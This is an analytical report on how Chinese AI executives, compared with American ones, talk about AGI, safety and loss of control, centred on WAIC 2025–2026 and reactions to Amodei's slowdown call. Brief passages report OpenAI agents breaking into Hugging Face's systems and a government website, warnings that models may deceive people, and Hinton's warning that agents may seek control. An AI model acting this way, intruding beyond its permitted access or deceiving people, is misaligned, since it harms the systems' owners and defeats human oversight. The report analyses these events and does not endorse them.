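An executive probably agrees with a policy if he held the view before officials did, repeats it in private, or keeps acting on it when it costs him money. Liang's support for open source meets the first two conditions. It is harder to judge whether he believes in his "historic mission" to improve software for Chinese chips. He used the phrase in a private meeting, which suggests he meant it, but a state-backed fund was among the investors in that funding round and may have had a representative there.

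An executive who borrowed an official phrase strategically would instead use it at state-hosted events and drop it when speaking to customers or foreign investors. Wu's opening at Wuzhen fits that pattern, although a speaker who sincerely supports a policy may also mention it only where it is relevant. Speech drafts or instructions from a company's government affairs staff could show whether the borrowing was strategic, and former employees might be able to describe them.

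Executives' silence is the hardest to interpret because fear of officials, commercial caution and lack of interest can all produce it. In May 2026, for example, Liang told investors that AI could replace workers but didn't discuss what would happen to them. Political fear is a weak explanation for that omission because the Five-Year Plan refers to AI's effect on employment several times, so the subject was plainly acceptable by March.

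Fear of saying something the Party dislikes has also become a weaker explanation for silence about losing control of AI. An executive is unlikely to get into trouble for repeating a concern that Xi has expressed in public, but he could still worry that admitting such a danger in his own models would lead to the stricter rules Schaefer expects. The most useful evidence would come from asking the same direct question of leaders who had avoided the subject before July 2026. If they still wouldn't answer, commercial caution or lack of interest would be a more likely reason than fear of the Party's disapproval.

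## Speeches at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference

Chinese AI executives and the officials who set AI policy both attend the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, so executives should be more likely to match the government's language there than elsewhere. Ten central government departments, including the foreign, science and industry ministries, hosted the 2026 conference with Shanghai's government, according to *2026世界人工智能大会官宣* (2026), a blog's summary of the official press conference.

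### A trade fair joined to a diplomatic meeting

The conference's full name also includes "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". In 2024 Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks and Shanghai's Party secretary announced a declaration on AI governance, as Concordia AI (2024) reported. At the 2025 conference, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to Geopolitechs (2025). In 2026, the day before Xi Jinping opened the conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the organization.

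The trade fair has also grown. The 2025 figures below come from the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality and from Zhang's *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration* (2025). Most of the 2026 figures come from China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theme | "Global Solidarity in the AI Era" | "AI Partnership for a Brighter Future" |
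| Most senior speaker | Premier Li Qiang | President Xi Jinping |
| Invited guests | About 1,200 | More than 1,400 |
| Winners of top science prizes | 12 | 11 |
| Exhibitors | Over 800 | 1,117 |
| Exhibition space | 70,000 square metres | Over 100,000 square metres |
| Groups of buyers | 156 | 177 |
| Large projects signed | 32, worth over 45 billion yuan | 32, worth over 40.9 billion yuan |

Buyers at the 2026 conference announced plans to spend 20.36 billion yuan (US$3 billion), a quarter more than the year before. These plans may not all lead to sales, but they give exhibitors a good reason to talk about what their products can do now.

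Speakers at the main forum are a mix of officials, prize-winning scientists and a few executives. In 2026 the scientists included Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A vice-minister of industry, a vice-mayor of Shanghai and the heads of two chip companies also spoke, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). The public mostly sees the exhibition. Samm Sacks wrote in DigiChina's forum on the conference that the leaders spoke in a separate building across the street.

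Executives who please officials can gain more than a place on the programme. Graylin and colleagues report that local governments offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, and that people often call this access the most valuable of the three. Those leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A founder helps them make their case by talking about factories and new industries, but not by talking about mass unemployment or a machine that nobody can switch off.

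Yan Junjie of MiniMax gave a WAIC keynote in July 2025, and in 2026 he became the second founder of a foundation model company to attend the premier's symposium, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. The keynote may have helped him get the invitation, but MiniMax's stock market listing that January could explain it by itself. The first such founder, Liang Wenfeng, was invited even though he hardly ever gives speeches.

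### Yan Junjie's "Everyone's AI"

Yan spoke on the opening day in 2025. In MiniMax's transcript (2025), he said that AGI will become a reality and "must serve the many, not the few". He expected a company to build it together with its users. Since he had reportedly doubted that more users lead to better models, he may have meant this more as a promise than as a research plan.

He told the Shanghai audience about AI redrawing Haibao, the mascot of the city's 2010 World Expo, at local landmarks. He also said users had made more than 300 million videos with MiniMax's Hailuo model in six months, and that making a good animation now took less than a day instead of weeks.

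The most widely repeated figures were about MiniMax itself. Zhang, reporting for TMTPost, wrote that AI generated 70% of the company's code and performed 90% of its data analysis. In MiniMax's own transcript, Yan said that AI had "supported or generated" those shares. This claim is much weaker, because it could include code that a programmer wrote after asking a chatbot one question. Yan did not say how much of the work AI generated and how much it only supported.

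Yan said that inference, or running a finished model, had become about ten times cheaper in a year and could become ten times cheaper again within one or two. TechNode's *MiniMax CEO predicts another 10x drop in AI inference costs* (2025) also describes a price war in which custom AI projects that sold for over 10 million yuan in 2023 were going for as little as 200,000. Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make AI cheap for everyone. Yan said that a chatbot conversation had used a few thousand tokens a year earlier, while one agent session could use millions. That is roughly 1,000 times as many, so even at a tenth of the price per token, the session would cost about 100 times as much as the earlier conversation, though it might still be good value if it replaced a day's work.

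His prediction about training costs was less accurate. He said models had barely grown in a year and a half and that he didn't expect the cost of training one to rise much. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's plans for its next Qwen models have since pointed to larger sizes and higher training costs.

The only danger Yan discussed was a social one, monopoly, which he thought unlikely. He gave three reasons: companies train models towards different goals, advanced applications combine several models, and open-source developers are catching up. He conceded that closed models might still perform best. This weakens his argument, because a few companies could then control the most important systems. In explaining the first reason, he used "alignment" to mean giving models different strengths, such as reliability or imagination. He also said that better models help MiniMax build even better ones, and that "the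 ceiling is nowhere in sight", but he didn't ask who would supervise that process. Less than six months later, MiniMax warned investors in its prospectus that advanced models might deceive people.

Yan's message closely matched that of Premier Li Qiang, who had told the same conference that AI should be a public good and not a tool of technological monopoly. But MiniMax calls "Intelligence with Everyone" its founding vision, so Yan may not have needed to adapt the message. The organisers could have chosen a founder who already expressed similar views.

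### What the companies said in 2026

Yin Qi (印奇), the chairman of StepFun, spoke at the main forum in 2026. In the organisers' press release, *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), he describes AI agents with physical bodies that transform industry through new operating systems, better hardware and global networks. *WAIC Highlights Part Two* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that StepFun also showed a phone, the StepX Neo, whose operating system it had designed around agents instead of touch.

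Yin made bolder predictions at a product launch for Qianli Technology, which he also chairs. Huanqiu reported him as saying that 2026 would be the first year of AGI and that AI would surpass people at programming. The press release contains no similar predictions, but it covers his WAIC speech in a single sentence, so he may have said something similar there that the organisers left out.

The other companies kept a lower profile, at least on the opening day:

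- **Zhipu** issued a statement without naming a speaker. It said that AI competition isn't a zero-sum game and that true security comes from openness, not isolation. Tang Jie had made the same argument in his letter to staff a week earlier.
- **Alibaba** showed an AI server from its chip company, T-Head. A T-Head vice president, Gao Hui, was due to speak the next day about cloud providers serving AI agents instead of human engineers.
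- **Moonshot** had released Kimi K3 the day before the conference. Sacks found its booth rather bare, with free tokens on offer to visitors who followed the company on social media.
- **MiniMax** had no speaker in the organisers' summary of the main forum.

The conference had 158 forums and similar sessions where any of these companies' leaders could have spoken. Eddie Wu instead presented his superintelligence roadmap at Alibaba's own event in both years, and Tang set out his AGI plan in a letter.

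### Counting the opening-day statements

Yicai, a Shanghai business news service, gathered the views of nearly 30 business leaders on the first day of the conference. *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 Chinese companies and three foreign or international ones. It names a speaker for every Chinese company except Zhipu. Many of the 24 appear in more than one row of this table.

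| Subject | Chinese companies, out of 24 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | 0 | None |
| Safety or security | 3 | A safety assessment for humanoid robots (Keenon Robotics) |
| Applications | 19 | Driverless delivery vans (Neolix) |
| State policy or China's place in the world | 8 | Embodied AI in the national roadmap (Wuxin Technology) |
| Openness or cooperation | 10 | Shared data and joint research (Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center) |

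Jiang Xu of Light Robotics, who wants models to surpass human abilities in the physical world, comes closest to discussing AGI. Three companies mention safety. Keenon focuses on robots, Zhipu on openness, and the software company Intsig on a "secure" global ecosystem and compliance with data rules. None of them discusses an AI system that resists correction.

Some of the counts depend on judgement. Three more executives mention governance but not safety, and including them would double the count in that row. Dawning's description of its computing cluster as entirely Chinese-made could count as a ninth appeal to the nation, but the wording may be Yicai's rather than the company's.

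Three of the 24 speakers echoed the conference's theme, 智能伙伴，共创未来 (literally "intelligent partners, creating the future together"). One executive hoped that agents would form an "intelligent partner network", another that AI would become an "active care partner" for old people, and a third that his cable company's services would become residents' "intelligent partners". The similar wording is probably not a coincidence. It suggests that public relations staff had read the programme, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their views.

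The sample can't support much more than that. Peng and colleagues give most speakers only a sentence or two, in translation, and leave out the questions. Most of the sample is robot makers and software firms, and few of the 24 are known for building large general models. Yicai concludes that Chinese companies are moving on from a race based only on model capabilities, but most of these companies were never in that race. The lack of AGI mentions is therefore good evidence about the tone of the day, but not about Zhipu or Moonshot.

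### The scientists' warnings

The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton attended WAIC for the first time in 2025. He told the opening session that AI agents may develop their own goals and seek control, and that traditional safeguards might then fail. He called for an international coalition to keep such systems aligned with human values. Yan also mentioned Hinton that day, but only as a pioneer of deep learning.

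Turing Award winner Andrew Yao (姚期智) said AGI was arriving faster than people had imagined and that experts feared it would be smarter than humans and hard to control, according to GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025). He added that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantee. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting method will always put a list in order, but nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never help with an attack.

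Zhang's report on the opening omits this and mentions only Yao's concern about a digital divide between countries. Since Zhang left out the most alarming part of a famous scientist's remarks, other reporters may have done the same with executives' remarks.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文) directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2025 he held a public dialogue with Hinton at a session on AGI and science, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). He argued for "endogenous safety" (内生安全), meaning protection built into the system, which China Electronics News, a trade newspaper, compared to an immune system. A year later, Xi used the same Chinese word, 内生, for AI's "inherent" risks. By then Zhou was discussing how to engineer this kind of safety. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's colleagues, heard him describe a single process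 for testing a model's abilities, safety, use of tools and behaviour as an agent throughout its life.

Zhou's laboratory builds large models, so he is hard to classify as either a scientist who worries about AI or an executive who sells it. Triolo points out that building models gives the laboratory the skills to test other companies' models but also makes it their competitor. He found little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal power to inspect those models before release.

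Zeng Yi, who has argued for slowing down, goes further than Zhou in warning about the dangers. His Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has developed tests for catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo saw researchers linked to the institute at workshops and policy discussions during the 2026 conference, but he doesn't describe a speech by Zeng.

On the main stage that year, Bengio asked for mandatory safety checks, standard ways of managing risk and a fair distribution of AI's gains. Sutton spoke about how to make AI more capable. Much as Wu and Liang do, he argued that today's language models depend on human data and that general intelligence will need feedback from the real world. In 2026, Yao chaired a new academic conference within WAIC that accepted 57 of 282 papers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global*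 (2026).

On the main stage, scientists did most of the talking about the risk of losing control of AI, and after July 2026 they had Xi's support. Other officials sounded more like the executives. Ke Jixin, the vice-minister of industry, began with AI in industry and more capable robots, then promised technical standards and a trial of ethics reviews.

The clearest exception among business speakers in 2025 was Eric Schmidt, the American former chief executive of Google, who said that China and the United States should agree on red lines for subjects such as weapons control and AI that copies itself. In 2026 Tony Li of Keenon asked for a safety assessment and entry standards for robots in different settings. He also wanted China to turn its early lead into influence over global standards. Strict entry rules could benefit a robot maker already in the market, such as Keenon.

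Chinese AI companies also took part in safety discussions away from the main stage, so their leaders' speeches may not reflect all of their safety work. Triolo saw major developers at technical workshops alongside safety institutes. An association of Chinese safety organisations also held a closed-door evening on evaluating frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

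### What visitors heard off the stage

The smaller forums that Sacks attended were mostly about agents. Speakers discussed problems with systems that already exist or soon will, including whether an agent should have legal liability and whether a humanoid robot should carry an identity number for life. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that many experts feared misuse was developing faster than society's defences, with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure a particular concern.

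The Asia Society, an American non-profit, published the most detailed field report. Three of its four authors travelled to China, toured the exhibition, sat in closed meetings and talked to people in the corridors. They name few of those people and don't say how many labs they spoke to. This is normal for such work because people speak more freely when they won't be quoted.

Graylin contrasts the labs' working definition of AGI, "smart enough to do human work", with the idea of a conscious or godlike system. He doesn't attribute the phrase to anyone, so it may be his own summary. The definition fits Chinese policy and most of what executives said at WAIC, but Tang and Liang have given far more demanding ones. Graylin may have met engineers and managers with more modest ideas than their founders', or founders who spoke more modestly to an American visitor. His finding is good evidence that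 the practical definition is common in the industry, but not that the leaders of particular companies hold it.

He also heard several people argue that American chip controls make AI less safe, because labs short of computing power are more likely to test their models less thoroughly. This is plausible, but the people making the argument also want the chips, and a lab with more of them could use them all for a larger model.

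Graylin and Triolo give slightly different impressions of attitudes to safety. Graylin found the labs mostly concerned with compliance and thought that proposals about loss of control would make little progress. Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since 2025. They probably differ because of whom they met, since Graylin was describing companies and regulators, and Triolo mainly research institutes. Both heard interest in international cooperation on testing. Several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency.

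Such conversations are limited evidence, as one of Graylin's own examples shows. Lab leaders told him they felt no government pressure to stop releasing open models. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable ones. Graylin suggests that the labs may not have known, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits were narrower than they sounded. The lab leaders could also have known and chosen not to tell him.

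## Comparisons with American AI executives

Reuters reported in The Straits Times in September 2026 that Chinese AI leaders rarely discuss loss of control, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it gave no count of statements. No widely known study has made a proper comparison, which would involve collecting what chief executives in both countries said to similar audiences in the same months, then having people classify the statements without knowing who made them.

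Surveys of researchers are more systematic but leave out executives. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports replies from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. It asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia collectively gave a 50% chance of this within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those whose first degree was from North America. The survey is old and its Asian group was not limited to China, but it does not support the idea that Chinese leaders stay calm because experts around them consider AGI distant.

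September 2026 offers a rougher comparison, because leaders in both countries had to decide how to respond to the same proposal.

### The call to slow down and Beijing's answer

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that leading labs "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026).

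Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

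Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as they led Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and if every lead is judged too small, the slowdown will never start.

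The Chinese government responded within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that stoking fear, confrontation and cutthroat competition would only damage the global governance of AI, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. A Global Times commentary called the plan a Cold War tactic for holding China back. Part of the commentary overlapped with Amodei's concern, because it warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

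China Daily accused the Americans of trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes the newspaper as supporting cooperation between the two countries on risks neither can manage alone.

Some reports also count an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, as part of the response. The Insider, a Russian outlet relaying The Washington Post, quotes him as saying that some countries use talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. But the quoted words are about export controls, and his article appeared in a magazine the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so he may well have written them before he heard of the proposal.

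The charge that the plan would contain China is partly right, because Amodei said openly that he wanted China to stay behind. But this doesn't show that his safety concerns were a pretext. A slowdown by itself would reduce American labs' lead, and the chip controls were meant to offset that. He also urged Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing on international limits.

Global Times had a better argument when it pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, preparing new models and planning share sales.

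### Few replies from company leaders

Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, gave the clearest reply from a Chinese company leader. He said that Chinese labs couldn't yet perceive the risks that American labs were reporting, and that Chinese labs should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). An Oxford researcher agreed that Chinese labs couldn't yet perceive those risks.

Xu's conclusion doesn't follow easily from the premise that the dangers become visible only near the frontier. If so, a lab that speeds up will meet them sooner and with less time to prepare. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would gain if its customers built faster.

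The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and ByteDance don't appear to have answered Amodei publicly by December. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model for distillation. After that accusation, the founders of those three companies might have ignored any proposal from Anthropic, whatever they thought of the risks.

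NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, relaying Nikkei Asia, reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in a month and treats this as a sign that they had little appetite for slowing down. The releases are reasonable evidence that the companies didn't change course, but companies usually plan releases well before they read a rival's essay.

A later Free Press Journal article, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, describes a December forum in Hong Kong that followed new essays by Amodei and Altman. The "leaders" it quotes are researchers and policy advisers who don't speak for the seven companies.

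Their position was also closer to Amodei's than the headline implies. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said "Development is paramount", but he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, and asked for mandatory reporting of accidents, as in civil aviation. Amodei's new essay had proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A rule against systems that rewrite their own goals would cover some of the same systems without slowing the rest of the industry.

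### Liu Shengyu's essay

The most widely discussed Chinese reply came from Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a DeepSeek employee who writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. He posted it as an essay on his personal WeChat account on 13 or 14 September. Newspim, a South Korean news agency, gives its title as roughly "I had no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday".

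Liu wrote that within about a year, AI had gone from finding documents and bugs for him to optimising kernels by itself. He expected it to match his own work in another six months to a year. He kept going because he reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies' models would end his career anyway.

Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates Liu's description of two possible futures. In one, which Liu calls communism, AI greatly raises everyone's standard of living. In the other, which he names after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies own most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. Liu didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide advanced AI openly and cheaply. He wrote that Anthropic controlling AGI would be, "to put it dramatically", as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

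The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. Liu then wrote that the opinions were his own and that he hadn't set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was, according to iNews24, another South Korean outlet. By 18 September, DeepSeek had neither backed him nor asked him to remove the essay. The essay can't be read as company policy, although Liang Wenfeng made the same argument for open models in 2023.

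NDTV Profit presents Liu as rejecting Amodei's proposal that the leading labs slow down together, but the passages Zhang translates don't go that far. In those passages, Liu explains why one engineer can't stop the race by working more slowly. A joint slowdown could ease the pressure he describes. He would probably still refuse because he distrusts Anthropic, but that objection is about who would be in charge.

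Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, is a fair American counterpart. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Liu was frightened too, but mainly of the social risks of lost work and concentrated power. In Zhang's excerpts, the danger comes from the people who own the AI, and he doesn't describe a system its owners can't control.

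Two viral posts can't establish what employees in general think. Zhang found that responses to Liu's essay on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and that some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. This suggests that Liu's distrust is common on those forums, though people who comment on a viral post aren't a representative sample of Chinese engineers.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Security Council

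Reuters reported on 22 September that DeepSeek would brief the United Nations Security Council the next day, and that other Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had been invited to make statements. Global Times still expected both companies to speak on the evening of the meeting, Beijing time. Chinese experts said in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) that this showed the growing role of Chinese firms in global AI discussions.

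Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to have spoken at the UN briefing. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, published that day, lists executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Xinhua, China's state news agency, later named four invited speakers: Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the scientist Yoshua Bengio. Xinhua would have had good reason to report a speech by a Chinese company. DeepSeek or Moonshot could still have sent a written statement that reporters missed.

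It isn't clear why they didn't speak. They may have declined, or officials may have preferred to leave the subject to China's ambassador, Fu Cong. He asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for equal weight to be given to development and security.

Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main dangers and said AI could put all of humanity at risk if people managed it badly. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman warned that AI could make decisions people no longer understand or control.

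Delangue brought up Chinese AI himself. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems earlier in the year, Hugging Face defended itself with the help of a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A Chinese developer at the meeting could have explained both the benefit of looser restrictions and the danger of giving the same model to an attacker.

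### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists and the public agreed to it, but the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apparently did not.

The other prominent signatories from China were reportedly academics, including Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who moved to Tsinghua University. These names need checking against the list of signatures. Xue moderated the Hong Kong panel 14 months later and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which is consistent with having signed.

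The statement asked for much more than Amodei did in September 2026. Under his proposal, a lab could slow down for six months and then build superintelligence without anyone's consent. Zhang Peng signed the stricter demand, though he has talked about danger less often than Altman and Amodei have.

### The same questions for both groups

| Question | American leaders | Chinese leaders | Difference |
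| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is AGI? | OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | From "smart enough to do human work" to discoveries on the level of relativity | Small; the definitions overlap |
| When will it come? | Altman in 2025: superintelligence possible by 2030 | Zhang Peng doubts full superintelligence by 2030; Liang gives no date | Americans sound more certain, on few examples |
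| What could go wrong? | Amodei and Altman name loss of control | Tang Jie does too; Liang and Eddie Wu don't | Large |
| Should labs slow down? | Amodei, Altman and Musk say yes; Mark Zuckerberg reportedly says no | Xu says speed up; Zhang Peng signed a call for a ban | Both groups disagree among themselves |
| What about the other country? | Amodei wants the largest possible lead | Liang wants to cut the gap to six months or less | Both want to gain ground |

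Wu and Amodei are the closest comparison because both run companies that sell AI to businesses and both spoke in September 2026 about AI that improves itself. Amodei wanted companies to slow down so that people could keep control of it. Wu told Alibaba's customers about a month of self-improvement by the company's flagship model and presented it as a route to superintelligence. He did not mention control, and although his audience differed from Amodei's, he had left it out of earlier speeches too.

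The governments differed much less than those two executives did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua. Donald Trump said the United States would encourage AI, not restrain it. Xi Jinping met Trump the next day and said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, sounding closer to Amodei on that subject than Trump did.

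### American words and American conduct

Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause in February 2026. Seven months later, Amodei told the Security Council that the company "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that whatever it releases is safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). His essay had limited any slowdown to the size of the American lead. If a model needed a year of safety work and the lead was six months, Anthropic would have to wait the full year under the speech but only six months under the essay.

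Amodei and Altman published their next essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. If so, they have acted on their calls for a slowdown, but outsiders cannot easily check the pace of development inside either company.

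OpenAI's warnings also followed failures by its own systems, including the attack on Hugging Face. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files. Altman would find it hard to avoid the subject after such incidents, so his frankness is only partly evidence of greater concern.

Others in the American industry reject the alarm. Delangue told the Security Council that "fear-based narratives" are a poor basis for decisions. He said the biggest risk was that powerful AI would be concentrated in a few companies or countries. Liu makes a similar argument.

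### Why the two groups sound different

The labs' modest working definition of AGI does little to explain why some leaders discuss controlling AI and others don't. If it did, leaders who expect a useful office tool would worry less than those who expect something far beyond human ability. Tang fits this pattern, since his definition is very demanding and he discusses control. But Liang and Wu both expect AI that improves itself, and neither talks about controlling it. OpenAI also defines AGI by the work it can do, yet its chief executive warns about losing control.

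Having fewer public occasions to speak only partly explains why Chinese leaders say little about danger. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot did answer questions about it in 2024, though briefly. Nobody asked Liang about it in his three long conversations, which accounts for part of his silence. But Wu gives a keynote every September and chooses his own subject, so a lack of occasions doesn't explain his. A founder can also publish an essay without an invitation, as Amodei did and as Tang did in his letter to staff.

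Expressing alarm may also be politically riskier in China. If so, leaders would likely be franker in private, and in public once officials had raised a danger themselves. But Liang was no franker at a closed investor meeting, and most leaders stayed quiet about losing control of AI after Xi had mentioned it. Zhang Peng signed a public call for a ban, and his company, Zhipu, still listed its shares less than three months later.

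Politics better explains why nobody endorsed Amodei's plan. Once the foreign ministry and state newspapers had attacked it, a Chinese founder who agreed with him would have seemed to support American chip controls against his own company. Zhang of ChinaTalk says Chinese observers often doubt that the American fears are sincere and look for a commercial or anti-Chinese motive. A founder who repeated those fears could look naive as well as disloyal. Amodei and Altman faced a similar charge at home, because Trump had argued that China would benefit from doubts about AI development, according to The Straits Times. They still repeated their warnings at the Security Council, but a Chinese founder had more to lose because Amodei's plan would have cut off his supply of American chips.

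If the open-weight business model influences what leaders say, those whose companies give models away would be expected, in both countries, to warn about monopoly and say less about models that nobody can recall. Liu, Delangue and Yan Junjie of MiniMax all fit this pattern, despite working in different countries and jobs. Zuckerberg may fit too, since Meta has released many open models. But ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, and its leaders are no more outspoken about control than Liang is. Tang releases open weights but still discusses control. The business model therefore helps explain what these people emphasise, but it doesn't stop them from discussing other dangers.

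The best-supported explanation for why some executives refuse to slow down is that their companies are behind. A company that is behind gains little from a pause that preserves its competitors' lead, and Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Liang told investors that he wanted to close the gap quickly. Zuckerberg's reported view fits this explanation, because Meta has been trying to catch up. Musk's does not, because xAI has also been trying to catch up and he sided with Amodei.

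Xu's version of the argument, that Chinese labs can't yet see the dangers, is weaker. Forbes reported in 2026 that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents, including DeepSeek and Kimi models, to attack as many as 100 organisations, so at least two Chinese labs could already see misuse of their own products. MiniMax described deceptive AI to investors in January, when it was well behind the leaders. If Chinese founders were silent mainly because their labs were behind, they should say more about control as their models improve. Yang is an early test because Moonshot's K3 came close to the best closed models in July. By late September, he had reportedly still said almost nothing about control.
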